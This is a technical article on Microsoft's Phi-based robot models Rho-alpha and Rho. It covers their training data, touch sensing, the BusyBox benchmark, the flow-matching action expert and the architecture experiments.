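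The other complaint is that synthetic data narrows what a model knows, since the model learns only what its teacher wrote. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged this debate in 2023 but argued that a model could plausibly overtake its teacher on a narrow task. Microsoft's results with phi-1.5 give the complaint some support, because a version with web data added did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the version without it. Abdin and colleagues conceded that earlier Phi models had largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, but reported that phi-4 beat GPT-4 at answering questions in science and mathematics. This is good evidence that phi-4 did more than copy its teacher, but weak evidence against narrowness, since Phi's data favours science and mathematics. By 2026 the developers had settled on a more modest position. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a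 multimodal reasoning model* calls synthetic data a useful addition to good real data and "not a replacement".

For a robot, thin general knowledge is probably the least serious of these faults, because a task like inserting a plug doesn't require knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. It would matter more with unusual instructions, like those on which the two versions of RT-2 performed differently, and in other languages, since Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B mainly on English. Sensitivity to wording is worse, because people in a workshop will not phrase requests like the ones in a dataset.

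Weak perception is most worrying in mechanical tasks. Aneja and colleagues warn that the model has trouble with extremely detailed images, and its training leans towards screens, charts and documents. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from one collection of images, this general mix does not directly emphasise the physical relationships that matter most for controlling a robot, so they added data on them when they made Phi-Phy, Rho's backbone. They chose Phi for its ability relative to its size, since the backbone must share a robot's limited computing power with the action expert. Such benchmark scores were unreliable predictors of robot performance in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so neither Phi's loss to Qwen3-VL nor its scores relative to its size can establish whether it is a good backbone.

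### Licences, dates and the model behind Rho-alpha

Microsoft released phi-1 for others to use and evaluate, but withheld some details of how it generated the synthetic data, for proprietary reasons. Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B on 4 March 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially. It published the weights and the code for further training, and Aneja and colleagues said they planned to release part of the training data in the following months.

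Microsoft had announced Rho-alpha six weeks earlier, on 21 January, as The Robot Report noted at the time. The model card dates the end of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B's training to 21 February, so the finished model cannot have been Rho-alpha's backbone. Microsoft could have used an unfinished version or a smaller relative, such as the 5-billion-parameter test model, but this is guesswork. In the announcement, Microsoft named only the "Phi series". TechTalks' *Microsoft’s new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* (2026), published two days later with comments from the Microsoft research manager Andrey Kolobov, was no more specific, and neither was Microsoft's later product page, *Rho-Alpha*. The September report identifies the source of Rho's backbone, but not which Phi model Microsoft used for Rho-alpha in January.

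## The January 2026 announcement of Rho-alpha

Microsoft announced Rho-alpha, its Phi-based model for two-armed robots, on 21 January 2026. It called the model a "VLA+", its own term for a VLA with extra senses and extra ways to learn. Rho-alpha takes in touch as well as images and text, and Microsoft wanted it to keep learning from people after customers deployed it. The team was also working on adding force sensing, which typically measures the overall push on an arm rather than the pressure at its fingertips. "VLA+" is more a product label than a new category, because other groups had already added touch or force to VLAs, including Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *ForceVLA*.

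### Training data and intended customers

Microsoft co-trained Rho-alpha on recordings from physical and simulated robots, along with questions and answers about images from the web. The physical recordings came from commercial and public datasets. Microsoft generated the simulated recordings in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Microsoft gave no figures for the amount of each kind of data.

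Simulation mattered most for touch, because very few robot recordings include it. Goldberg's objection that simulators are inaccurate about contact seems to apply strongly here. Kolobov told TechTalks that the team used simulated data to give the model "a rough prior idea" of what touch signals look like and how they can help, and did not rely on the simulator being accurate. This modest use of simulation is plausible, since a sudden rise in pressure means contact even in a crude simulator. But Microsoft published no comparison of the model with and without the simulated data, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

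Microsoft was evaluating the model on two-armed setups and humanoid robots. But according to TechTalks, Rho-alpha controlled only manipulation, so it could not move a robot's wheeled base or a humanoid's body. Most of its training data also came from two-finger grippers, and a robot with a many-fingered hand or a suction cup would need additional data.

In the longer term, Microsoft wanted robot makers, integrators and users to train and adapt "cloud-hosted" models with their own data. It planned to offer Rho-alpha through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, and in the meantime organisations could apply for early access. Cloud hosting weakens the usual case for a compact backbone, which is strongest when the model runs on the robot itself. Microsoft may have meant for customers to train models in the cloud and run them locally, but it did not say so.

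### How touch enters the model

Rho-alpha's backbone receives images and words as tokens, but touch readings bypass it and go directly into the action expert, which also receives the backbone's output and measurements of the robot's position. Kolobov described touch as a continuous source of data about the forces at the gripper's fingertips. The action expert is a small part of the model, so it can process new readings faster than the backbone could. Kolobov said the design was meant to make the robot more reactive through its physical senses.

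Touch can be represented as tokens, although TechTalks explained the design choice by saying it cannot. *TacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted 120 pressure readings from a fingertip into 36 tokens and fed them into the backbone of π0.5 alongside the images and the instruction. The better reasons for Rho-alpha's design are speed and the risk of disturbing a backbone that has never processed touch.

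In January the robot could not yet react to resistance "instantly", although TechTalks also wrote that it could. Kolobov's long-term goal was to run the action expert, or part of it, much more often than the cameras and the backbone. Until then, a robot that hits the rim of a socket halfway through an action chunk will probably continue with the chunk until the model next runs. *AT-VLA* (2026) describes a model that does what Kolobov wanted. When a gate in the model classifies touch as useful, the action expert starts processing touch at a higher rate than its other inputs.

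Researchers disagree about where touch should enter a robot model. The survey *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes one group of models that treat touch like vision and language and adapt the backbone to it, and another that keep touch separate to preserve what the backbone has already learned. FTP-1, in the second group, has a dedicated touch network that its developers pretrained on 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 types of sensor.

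The ForceVLA experiments give limited support to Microsoft's choice. Yu and colleagues added force readings to π0 at different points and compared the success rates with a baseline of 45 per cent. Adding the readings after the backbone gave 60 per cent with a simple connection and 80 per cent with a more elaborate one. Adding them before the backbone gave 55 per cent with a simple connection, but with an elaborate module the robot failed every time. The researchers concluded that early force input disrupts a pretrained VLM, but the failure of one early design is weak evidence about early designs in general.

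*TAP-VLA* (Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues, 2026) added touch in a third way. It drew the forces on the fingertips as coloured lines on the camera images, a form π0.5 could already process. The robot succeeded in 94 of 120 trials, or 78 per cent. In one task, it sorted full medicine bottles from identical-looking empty ones and got 24 of 30 right. Models with no touch, or with touch added as extra images or extra tokens, succeeded in fewer than half of all trials and did no better than chance with the bottles. Neither the extra images nor the extra tokens went straight to the action expert, so the study didn't test Rho-alpha's design. It does show that touch sensors can add almost nothing if their signal enters the model in the wrong form.

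### What touch adds when the cameras can't see the contact

A gripper often hides the object it holds, and the last few millimetres of an insertion may be invisible from every camera. In the *TacVLA* experiments, a robot had to find an object inside a box and lift it out. The front camera could not see into the box, and the wrist camera had little light. π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 20 trials without touch and 14 of 20 with it. Without touch, the robot often lifted an empty gripper as if it had grasped the object. Zhang and colleagues had trained both versions on the same 50 demonstrations.

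Touch helped less where the cameras had a better view. In four tasks that involved taking apart interlocking pieces, it raised average success from 64 to 84 per cent, and most of the gain came from one sliding task in which the gripper partly hid the pieces. When the team blocked a camera during these tasks, the version with touch succeeded about twice as often as the one without. Two smaller models with no language backbone received the same touch readings and together succeeded in one of 40 attempts at the box. Touch alone was evidently not enough, though those models differed from π0.5 in several ways besides the backbone.

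A wrist camera can supply some of the same information as touch. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, using a small model (57 million parameters, no language backbone). They kept the demonstrations and training method fixed and varied only the inputs, and every version also had cameras further away. Each percentage in the table comes from 60 trials.

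| Task | Neither | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pen out of an opaque bag | 21.7 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7 | 46.7 | 71.7 | 65.0 |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. Adding touch to a robot that already had a wrist camera raised its success rate in plug insertion by 17 points, though this could also be due to chance. Touch did not help with placing a rigid block in plain view, where the robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time with or without it. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern with force sensing in a full-sized VLA, which gained 22.5 points in inserting a key and 17.5 in pushing a button, but little in wiping a board because the robot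 could nearly always do that without force sensing.

These results make touch a sensible addition for the kind of work Microsoft had in mind, but they don't show whether it improved Rho-alpha. Microsoft did not publish a comparison of the model with and without touch, and the Rho model it released in September has no touch input.

### BusyBox

Microsoft used BusyBox, a test device its own researchers designed, in six of the announcement's clips. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues presented it in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* at a robotics workshop in 2025. BusyBox is a 3D-printed box made of six modules: coloured buttons, sliders, switches, a knob, wires with plugs, and a display. The modules snap together, so a researcher can swap or turn them in under two minutes. Optional electronics record the position of every control ten times a second, so researchers can easily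 check whether the robot did what it was told.

The device tests what the team calls affordance generalisation, the ability to handle a new object with familiar parts. A person who has learned to use the box in one arrangement can use it in any other, since a button works the same way wherever it is. The researchers train a robot model on demonstrations with one arrangement and test it on others to see whether it can do this too.

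The team first tested π0 without any training on the box. It failed all 60 tasks, partly because most of its earlier training had been on other kinds of robot. The team then trained it further on 1,042 demonstrations with the original arrangement and tested it on that arrangement again, and it succeeded in 18 of the 60 trials. The table shows the main failures listed on Microsoft's project page for BusyBox.

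| Task | Successes in ten trials | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the knob | 5 | Turning it too far |
| Pull out a wire | 4 | Too weak a grip or pull |
| Push a button | 4 | Missing the button |
| Move a slider | 3 | Stopping in the wrong place |
| Flip a switch | 2 | Poor coordination of the two arms |
| Insert a wire | 0 | Misalignment |

The trained model failed all 120 trials on two rearranged boxes, mostly because it reached for the wrong module. It had apparently learned where to move the arm without learning what to look for.

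For a revised version of the paper, Fortier and colleagues (2026) expanded the dataset to 1,993 demonstrations and tested two stronger models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. Several hundred of the new recordings began from positions where earlier models had got stuck. The operators also turned the box by at most 20 degrees to either side, down from 60 in the first dataset. This change probably made the original arrangement easier to learn. The newer models' scores are therefore not directly comparable with π0's.

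The robot had 30 seconds for each instruction. It passed only if the task was complete at the end of that time and every other control was where it had started. If it set a slider correctly but knocked the knob, it failed. It also failed if it moved the slider to position 4, as instructed, and then carried on to 5. GR00T N1.6 lost some points this way because it often kept adjusting the controls after it had finished, whereas π0.5 normally stopped.

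Both models did fairly well on the original arrangement, except at inserting wires. Neither reliably reached a 10 per cent success rate on that task, so the team left it out of the main test. Both did much worse when the box was rearranged. When a module had moved, π0.5 often froze until time ran out, while GR00T N1.6 usually reached for the module's old position, even though a camera had the whole box in view. Performance also fell on modules that hadn't moved, such as the switches, perhaps because the modules around them had changed. On the most heavily rearranged box, the wires module was in its usual place but upside down. GR00T N1.6 failed every wire task there, and any wire it pulled out was the wrong colour.

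This result casts some doubt on the idea that a pretrained backbone gives a robot general visual knowledge. A modern VLM can easily find the red wire in a photograph, but a robot model trained on a single arrangement can succeed by remembering positions, without using the backbone's visual knowledge. Training on several arrangements might have taught the same models to look for the right module, so the result may be due as much to the training as to the models. It is still a realistic warning for customers, who would probably also collect demonstrations on one setup.

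### The demonstration videos

In the BusyBox clips, Rho-alpha pushes a green button with the right gripper, pulls out a red wire, flips a switch, turns the knob to position 5, turns the whole box clockwise and moves a slider to position 2. The clips run at normal speed. All six tasks belong to categories in the BusyBox dataset, and none of them is wire insertion, the category in which the earlier models had almost always failed. Microsoft did not say how many attempts each clip took, or whether the box was in an arrangement that the model had met in training. Without that second piece of information, the clips can't show whether Rho-alpha had the ability that BusyBox exists to test. (The September report gives BusyBox scores for Rho, which is a different matter from Rho-alpha.)

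Three more clips show a pair of UR5e arms, a common industrial model, fitted with touch sensors. In one, Rho-alpha puts a tray into a toolbox and closes the toolbox, and in another it takes the tray out and places it on a table. In the third, Rho-alpha is told to pick up a power plug and insert it into the bottom socket of a square surge protector. The right arm has trouble inserting the plug, and a person guides it in real time.

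To its credit, Microsoft disclosed this help in the caption. The clip still doesn't show the model succeeding alone, and the robot struggled with just the kind of task where touch is supposed to be useful. One failure is weak evidence that touch wasn't helping, since plug insertion is hard for most robots. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a robot with touch and a wrist camera failed half the time after about 200 demonstrations. It is also unclear how the person's guidance affected the model afterwards. To show that the robot learned from the correction, Microsoft would have needed to let it try again alone.

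There was also footage of a humanoid, with a caption that named no task.

### What the announcement left out

Microsoft did not give Rho-alpha's parameter count or name the Phi model inside it. It published no success rates or comparisons with other robot models, although its researchers already had a test, a dataset and results for π0 that would have made a comparison fairly easy. It promised a technical description "in the coming months". These omissions were not unusual for a research preview, but outsiders could not tell whether Rho-alpha was better or worse than existing open models.

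The announcement also did not explain why Microsoft had chosen Phi or show whether Phi had made the robot model any better. On a later product page, Microsoft says the model inherits Phi's efficiency and its "grounding", meaning its ability to connect words to what is in an image, but gives no measurements of either. Speed would have been the easiest to demonstrate, since a single figure for the time per action chunk would have allowed a comparison with π0.

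### Was Rho-alpha already learning from people?

Microsoft's two accounts of the learning half of "VLA+" differ on whether Rho-alpha can already improve during deployment or whether this is still a goal. On an undated Azure page, Microsoft writes that "our work enables Rho-alpha to continually improve during deployment" and that the model can keep learning "online", meaning while the robot is operating. On the Microsoft Research website, the same passage reads "we are working toward enabling" this improvement, and Microsoft describes the team as still "focused on" tools and techniques that would let the model learn from corrections.

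Microsoft Research published the page on 21 January, but Microsoft last modified it on the 26th, so the current wording may not be the original. Launch-day press coverage suggests that the stronger wording came first. The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026), which paraphrased the announcement closely, reported that Microsoft was "working to include" force sensing, but that the company claimed Rho-alpha "can continually improve" with human feedback. If the original text had presented both as goals, the article would probably have done the same.

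A Turing Post article first published the same day states that Rho-alpha learns from corrective feedback "online", a word that appears in the Azure text but not in the revised passage on the Microsoft Research page. The article has since been updated, so it is weaker evidence, but TechTalks also described the model on 23 January as continuing to learn once deployed.

Microsoft therefore very probably began with the stronger claim and softened it within five days. The revised page doesn't mention the change, and the reason is unknown. Microsoft may have noticed that it had promised more than the model could do. But on a later product page, it goes further than in the first Azure text, stating that the robot can adapt to new tasks "without an explicit retraining cycle".

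The softer wording fits the January evidence better. Microsoft's announcement materials included no measurements of Rho-alpha's performance before and after a set of corrections, and the only correction they showed was a person guiding the plug. Microsoft first published such measurements in September, for Rho.

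## How the September 2026 model connects a Phi backbone to two robot arms

Rho combines a 4.68-billion-parameter backbone called Phi-Phy with a 542-million-parameter action expert. Microsoft had disclosed very little about Rho-alpha's internal design, but in September Bagaria and colleagues published Rho's dimensions in enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much computation each decision requires.

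### Phi-Phy

Microsoft distilled Phi-Phy from a larger model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Both consist of a SigLIP 2 image encoder, a projector and a language model. Phi-Phy's language model has 32 layers, or decoder blocks, each of which revises the 3,072 numbers that represent each token. The image encoder has only 428 million parameters, so most of Phi-Phy's parameters are in the language model.

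Bagaria and colleagues do not explain how they distilled Phi-Phy, and they publish no scores for it on ordinary vision-language tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the larger model's ability Phi-Phy kept at less than a third of the size. Phi-Phy is close in size to the 5-billion-parameter test model that Aneja and colleagues used to compare image encoders, but Microsoft does not connect the two in its description of Rho.

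The team says it chose Phi for efficiency, because the backbone has to share computing power with the action expert. But Phi-Phy is not especially small for a robot model's backbone, since most VLA backbones have between two and four billion parameters.

The main alternative was to build on a video generator. A network trained to predict video has already learned something about how objects move, whereas a VLM has to learn this from robot recordings. But video uses far more tokens than still images, so training needs more compute and the robot responds more slowly. Bagaria and colleagues had also seen few controlled comparisons of the two approaches, and Microsoft could distil a backbone from Phi to meet its own requirements. The choice may not be permanent, because the team is already evaluating versions of Rho that predict future images as well as movements.

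### The extra training data

Because Phi's usual training data leans towards screens and documents, the team added data meant to improve Phi-Phy's physical perception before it learned any movements. Phi-Phy's final training mix had about 100 million records, and roughly 6 million of them came from three new sources:

- public datasets about space and position, including RoboPoint, which trains a model to point at places in an image, and XVR, which covers relations between different camera views;
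- questions about several images at once, which the team made by reworking existing questions about single images;
- artificial puzzles about charts and screens, in which the model must spot a difference or find the odd one out.

Another 30 million records covered more general perception, such as captions, whether an object is present, and where things are on a screen.

Much of the new material has less to do with physical scenes than its purpose suggests. Bagaria and colleagues list ten kinds of multi-image question from the second and third sources, and eight of them concern screenshots, charts or documents, such as finding the screenshot that uses a different font. Only one kind, counting boats or other objects across several photographs, clearly involves ordinary scenes. Multi-image questions could still help a robot, since it has to combine views from several cameras and notice what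 has changed. The public datasets are closer to what a robot needs, but the team does not say how many of the 6 million records came from them.

It is also unclear whether the new data helped, because the Phi-Phy team published no comparison of the model with and without it. Zhang and colleagues had seen no benefit from short rounds of extra training in skills such as pointing. The Phi-Phy team mixed its data into the VLM's main training instead of adding it at the end, which may work better. The team did test a related practice, mixing spatial questions into the later robot training.

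### What goes in

Rho takes up to three camera views, typically one of the whole table and one from each wrist. Each view becomes 256 tokens, so three views produce 768, and the instruction adds a few more. The images are low-resolution, which limits how useful the fixed camera is for fine work. If its view covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about four millimetres, and a plug blade six millimetres wide spans less than two pixels. The wrist cameras get much closer, so they probably supply most of the detail for inserting a plug.

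As in Rho-alpha, measurements of the robot's own position go straight to the action expert. A simple conversion turns them into one token.

Rho uses only the current images, so if a gripper hides the socket, the model can't use an earlier image to locate it. It also has to infer from the current scene how far the task has progressed. This is easy when each stage looks different, as when a tray is either in the toolbox or on the table, and harder when two stages look alike.

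### What comes out

Rho describes each arm's movement with ten numbers. Three give the gripper's change of position, six give its change of orientation and one sets how far it should open. Orientation uses six numbers because they change smoothly as the gripper turns. Three angles would be enough to describe it, but an angle can jump from 359 degrees to 0. Two arms need 20 numbers, and Rho has room for 32, leaving 12 for robots with more to control.

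Rho measures each target from where the gripper was at the start of the action chunk. Measuring from the previous movement would make small errors add up quickly. If Rho used fixed positions in the workspace, it could more easily memorise where things usually are, which seems to be why earlier models failed when researchers rearranged the BusyBox.

Using gripper positions instead of joint angles also lets different arms share one format. Microsoft released versions of Rho for three two-armed robots: the YAM Box, with six joints per arm; the Universal Robots AI Trainer, with two industrial UR5e arms; and the FR3 Duo, with two Franka arms of seven joints each. On the YAM Box, a conventional controller converts each target gripper position into joint positions. The other two robots use impedance control, which makes an arm behave somewhat like a spring pulling the gripper towards its target.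 The arm gives a little when it meets resistance, which helps with insertions even though Rho receives no touch input.

### From noise to a movement

The action expert generates movements by flow matching. In training, the computer takes a movement from a recording and mixes it with random noise. A number *t* between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

xₜ = t × noise + (1 − t) × action

When *t* is 1, the mixture is pure noise, and when *t* is 0, it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t*, the robot's position and the output of Phi-Phy. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the mixture changes as *t* increases:

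velocity = noise − action

Suppose one number in a recorded movement is 0.4. Rho's pretraining uses a scale on which −1 and 1 mark the ends of the usual range, so if a gripper normally moves up to five centimetres either way, 0.4 means two centimetres. If the noise is −1.0, the mixture at *t* = 0.5 is 0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3. The correct velocity is −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 at every value of *t*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and −1.4.

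When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in, so the model starts from pure noise and goes from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0 in ten equal steps. Each step subtracts a tenth of the predicted velocity. If the prediction is perfect, the first step takes the number from −1.0 to −1.0 − 0.1 × (−1.4) = −0.86, the second takes it to −0.72, and the tenth takes it to 0.4.

If the prediction were perfect, one full-length step would also reach 0.4. The network needs several steps because a scene often allows more than one good movement. If half the operators passed an obstacle on one side (0.4) and half on the other (−0.4), a network trained with the same squared-error rule to output the movement directly would predict the average, zero, and drive the gripper into the obstacle.

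With flow matching, the average affects only the early steps. Starting from noise of −1.0, the two possible velocities are −1.4 and −0.6, so the network predicts −1.0 and the number moves to −0.9. As the noise shrinks, the number becomes better evidence of which side to choose. A perfectly trained network would finish at −0.4 from this start, and at 0.4 if the noise had been 1.0. The initial noise can therefore determine which of several good movements the robot makes, and Rho's method of learning from corrections relies on this.

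Rho does this for a whole action chunk at once. Each moment in the chunk has one token containing the targets for both arms, so the network always generates their movements together. Each of the expert's 12 blocks performs three operations. First, the movement tokens exchange information with one another and with the token for the robot's position, which helps keep the chunk smooth and the arms coordinated. Next, they get information about the images and the instruction from Phi-Phy's output. Finally, the block processes each token separately. The value of *t* adjusts all three operations, because removing heavy noise differs from making a last correction.

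### Reading the backbone partway through

The action expert uses the output of the 14th of Phi-Phy's 32 decoder blocks. This output represents each image or word token as a list of 3,072 numbers, which a conversion layer reduces to 2,048 for the expert. All 12 of the expert's blocks use the same converted lists. The backbone runs once for each new set of images, and the expert reuses the lists in all ten steps.

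In principle, the robot can then skip blocks 15 to 32. Bagaria and colleagues do not say how many parameters this would save, but the number can be calculated from the widths they published. Each block has about 113 million parameters, with 38 million for exchanging information between tokens and 75 million for processing each token. This assumes that the second part has three matrices of weights, a common design, and that the model has a separate output layer for writing words. Under these assumptions, the parts add up to the published total of 4.68 billion. The figures in the table are calculated on the same basis, in millions of parameters.

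| Part of Rho | Size | Needed for a movement |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder and projector | 441 | 441 |
| Table that turns words into numbers | 308 | 308 |
| Decoder blocks 1 to 14 | 1,585 | 1,585 |
| Decoder blocks 15 to 32 | 2,038 | 0 |
| Output layer for writing words | 308 | 0 |
| Action expert | 542 | 542 |
| Total | 5,222 | 2,876 |

A control decision would need about 2.9 billion of Rho's 5.22 billion parameters. At the usual precision, those take up about 5.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 10.4 for the full model. This would make Rho's working size slightly smaller than π0's, even though Rho has a larger backbone.

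Using the output of block 14 saves computation only if the software stops there. In the published description, the team says that NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which also takes its information from a middle layer, discards the layers above it, but does not say whether Rho does. If the released code runs all 32 blocks and then uses the output of the fourteenth, every query runs through about two billion parameters unnecessarily. A user could fix that without retraining the model.

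The later blocks are used during co-training, when Rho answers questions about images and needs all 32 blocks to write the answers. Robot recordings can't train these later blocks, because the training signal from the action expert enters at block 14 and travels only back towards the image input.

The expert is only a tenth of the model, but its size affects speed disproportionately. When a graphics card serves a single robot, it can spend much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Ten passes through the expert require about 5.4 billion parameter fetches, compared with about 2 billion for one pass through the image encoder and the first 14 blocks. The backbone probably still does more arithmetic, since it processes at least 768 tokens and the expert at most 51. Judging by these rough counts, a smaller expert could make the robot noticeably faster.

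### Keeping the backbone's knowledge

Attaching a new action expert can damage the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in π0. The expert starts with random parameters, and the training signals it sends back can disrupt what the VLM has already learned. In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. When the VLM was frozen to prevent this damage, the robot failed every time.

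One alternative was to drop the expert and have the VLM write out movements as symbols. This preserved more of the VLM's knowledge, but the model took about 750 milliseconds to write out one second of movement, so it could make 1.3 decisions a second, compared with 10 for π0. Knowledge insulation uses both methods. During training, the VLM learns to write movements as symbols, which teaches it what robot control requires, while a barrier stops the expert's training signals from reaching it. On the robot, only the expert generates movements.

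Rho has no such barrier, so in pretraining the expert's signals reach the image encoder and the first 14 blocks of Phi-Phy. However, the backbone's learning rate is a hundredth of the expert's. The questions about images are a second safeguard. The team also froze the table that turns words into numbers.

Bagaria and colleagues justify this choice by the amount of data. They estimate that the experiments favouring knowledge insulation used more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings. A later study of another open model, MolmoAct2, used less data and found little difference between a design with insulation and a simpler one without it. Rho's data is closer in scale to MolmoAct2's. The argument is reasonable but relies on other people's experiments. According to the list of contributions, a member of the Rho team implemented knowledge insulation, but the team published no results for it.

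The Rho team also acknowledges that it has not systematically tested how well Rho follows varied instructions or copes with different wording. Training damaged these abilities in π0, and without such tests nobody outside the team can be sure that Rho's gentler training protects them.

### How often the robot needs a new chunk

During pretraining, the action chunk has room for 50 movements, and the accompanying settings have the robot carry out 25 before it queries the model again. The YAM Box and the FR3 Duo run at 30 movements a second, so 25 movements take 0.83 seconds. The robot therefore needs a new chunk 1.2 times a second, compared with twice a second for π0.

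This schedule is undemanding. If Rho took 73 milliseconds per query, as π0 does on a good consumer graphics card, and the arm waited each time, it would stand still about 8 per cent of the time. With a delay of 750 milliseconds, it would stand still almost half the time.

Avoiding the pauses altogether is harder, because Rho fills only about one second of each chunk with real movements. At 30 movements a second, that fills 30 of the 50 places, and the rest is padding. If the robot starts computing the next chunk after the twenty-fifth movement, it has five movements left, which gives it 167 milliseconds to finish. It could start earlier and give itself up to half a second, but it would have to query the model more often. Bagaria and colleagues note that Rho works with real-time chunking, the method that joins a new chunk smoothly to the old one.

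The AI Trainer makes 18 movements a second, so its one-second chunk contains only 18 real movements. It therefore can't carry out 25 per query and needs at least one query a second. In simulation, the team had the robot carry out half of each chunk, which was 16 of 32 movements in one benchmark and 8 of 16 in another. The team does not say how many movements the robots carried out per query in the main physical tests, so the figure of 1.2 queries a second, which describes the pretraining settings, may not match those tests.

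By the end of a run of 25 movements, the images they are based on are at least 0.83 seconds old. The robot can act on newer images by querying the model more often, but only if the model is fast enough.

Rho's actual speed is unknown because the technical report gives no measured delay. The report gives the number and type of graphics cards used in training but does not name the computer that ran the model during the robot tests. These omissions are surprising because Rho's makers chose its backbone for efficiency. The computer may not have been on the robot. In the same month, Microsoft Research's *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (2026) reported that running AI models outside the robot can improve task success and efficiency.

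### Which design choices made a difference

The team's published architecture experiments all test the action expert or its connection to Phi-Phy. None replaces Phi-Phy with another VLM, so they can't show whether Phi was a good choice of backbone.

The experiments used RoboEval, a set of eight simulated tasks for two arms, such as lifting a pot by both handles, closing a box and passing a cube from one gripper to the other. The researchers trained each version of the model on about 15 per cent of the pretraining data, then for 40,000 steps on the eight tasks. They tested each version in three rounds of 800 attempts. They first varied the expert's shape. Its width is the number of values that represent each token, and each block divides those values among several attention heads, which work in parallel to find relations between tokens.

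| Width | Heads | Values per head | Blocks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 61.7% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 64.0% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 64.2% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 62.3% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 67.3% |

Doubling the number of blocks made almost no difference. Doubling the width helped only when the heads stayed at 128 values each. The last two versions differ only in how they divide the same width into heads, so the five-point gap between them can't be due to size. With 2,400 attempts per version, chance in testing alone should shift each score by about one point, and the largest gap in the table is more than five points.

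Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the team does not report training any version twice. A single model's scores could also vary more between rounds than that one-point figure suggests, since the standard deviation across three rounds was 3.5 points in a related experiment. The widest version's advantage over the worst one is probably real, but the difference between 62.3 and 64.0 per cent may be due to chance.

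Bagaria and colleagues suggest that precise tasks allow only a narrow range of successful movements, and that a wide expert with fairly large heads can represent that range more accurately. They report that most of the gain came from lifting a flat book off a table, stacking blocks and putting a book on a shelf. This fits their explanation, but they don't give scores by task for each expert shape.

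The team then shrank the best version, which had 1.649 billion parameters. A large share of these were in the parts that adjust each block to the current value of *t*. Having all the blocks share one set of these parts, with small corrections for each block, removed 767 million parameters and left the success rate at 67.3 per cent. Switching to a form of attention that needs less computation, because groups of heads share some of their calculations, reduced the expert to 693 million parameters, with a success rate of 67.2 per cent. Cutting the number of blocks from 16 to 12 gave the final size of 542 million parameters and a success rate of 67.1 per cent.

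With two-thirds fewer parameters, the expert scored 0.2 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is the most useful of the architecture results for anyone who wants to run Rho on a modest computer. Because the expert runs ten times per query, the smaller version saves about 11 billion parameter fetches per query, several times as many as skipping the last 18 blocks of the backbone.

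The team repeated part of the comparison on LIBERO, an easier benchmark. The narrow expert scored 97.3 per cent and the wide one 97.8, which left little room for any design to do better. RoboEval is more informative, but the team used the same eight RoboEval tasks first to choose Rho's design and then to compare Rho with other companies' models, so the comparison with those models probably favours Rho slightly.

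In a final experiment, the team tested whether the expert should read more than one of Phi-Phy's blocks. Success was 67.3 per cent when all the expert's blocks read the same Phi-Phy block and 60.5 per cent when successive blocks read different ones. Reading a single block also needs less memory. Reading several might have been expected to help, because early blocks might preserve more detail about the image and later ones more about the meaning of the instruction.

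This result may not hold for other robot models. In π0, the expert has as many layers as the VLM and reads every VLM layer through a kind of connection that the team did not test. The team also published no comparison of block 14 with any other single block. NVIDIA had found that a middle layer worked better than the last one for GR00T N1, so stopping partway is sensible, but block 10 or block 20 might work just as well for Rho.

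## How Rho was trained in stages

Microsoft trained Rho in three stages: pretraining on many kinds of robot, embodiment midtraining on many tasks with one kind of robot, and task finetuning on demonstrations of the target task. Developers commonly skip the middle stage, so their models have to learn a new robot and a new task at the same time.

Bagaria and colleagues argue that this wastes demonstrations. If a laboratory records 150 demonstrations of moving a plug from one power strip to another, at 30 seconds each, it has 75 minutes of data covering only the part of the table where the plug and strips lay. The model has to learn the task from this data, along with how far the arms reach, how they move and how the scene looks through this robot's cameras. An arm's reach is the same for every task, so a model could learn it once, from other tasks, before the laboratory records any demonstrations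 with the plug.

Pretraining produced a general model called Rho-base. Midtraining Rho-base produced three more models, one each for the YAM Box, the UR AI Trainer and the FR3 Duo. Users can finetune any of the four.

### The pretraining data

The team calls its pretraining mixture Rho-Tomyum. It is 90 per cent demonstrations and 10 per cent questions about images. The demonstrations come from public and proprietary collections and cover more than a dozen kinds of robot. In some, a person did the task without a robot, holding a gripper of the type fitted to YAM arms.

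Nearly all the demonstrations use two arms or two grippers. The exception is a small selection from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection. The team left out several of its best-known datasets, including DROID. Training draws on each source at a fixed rate so the largest datasets don't dominate.

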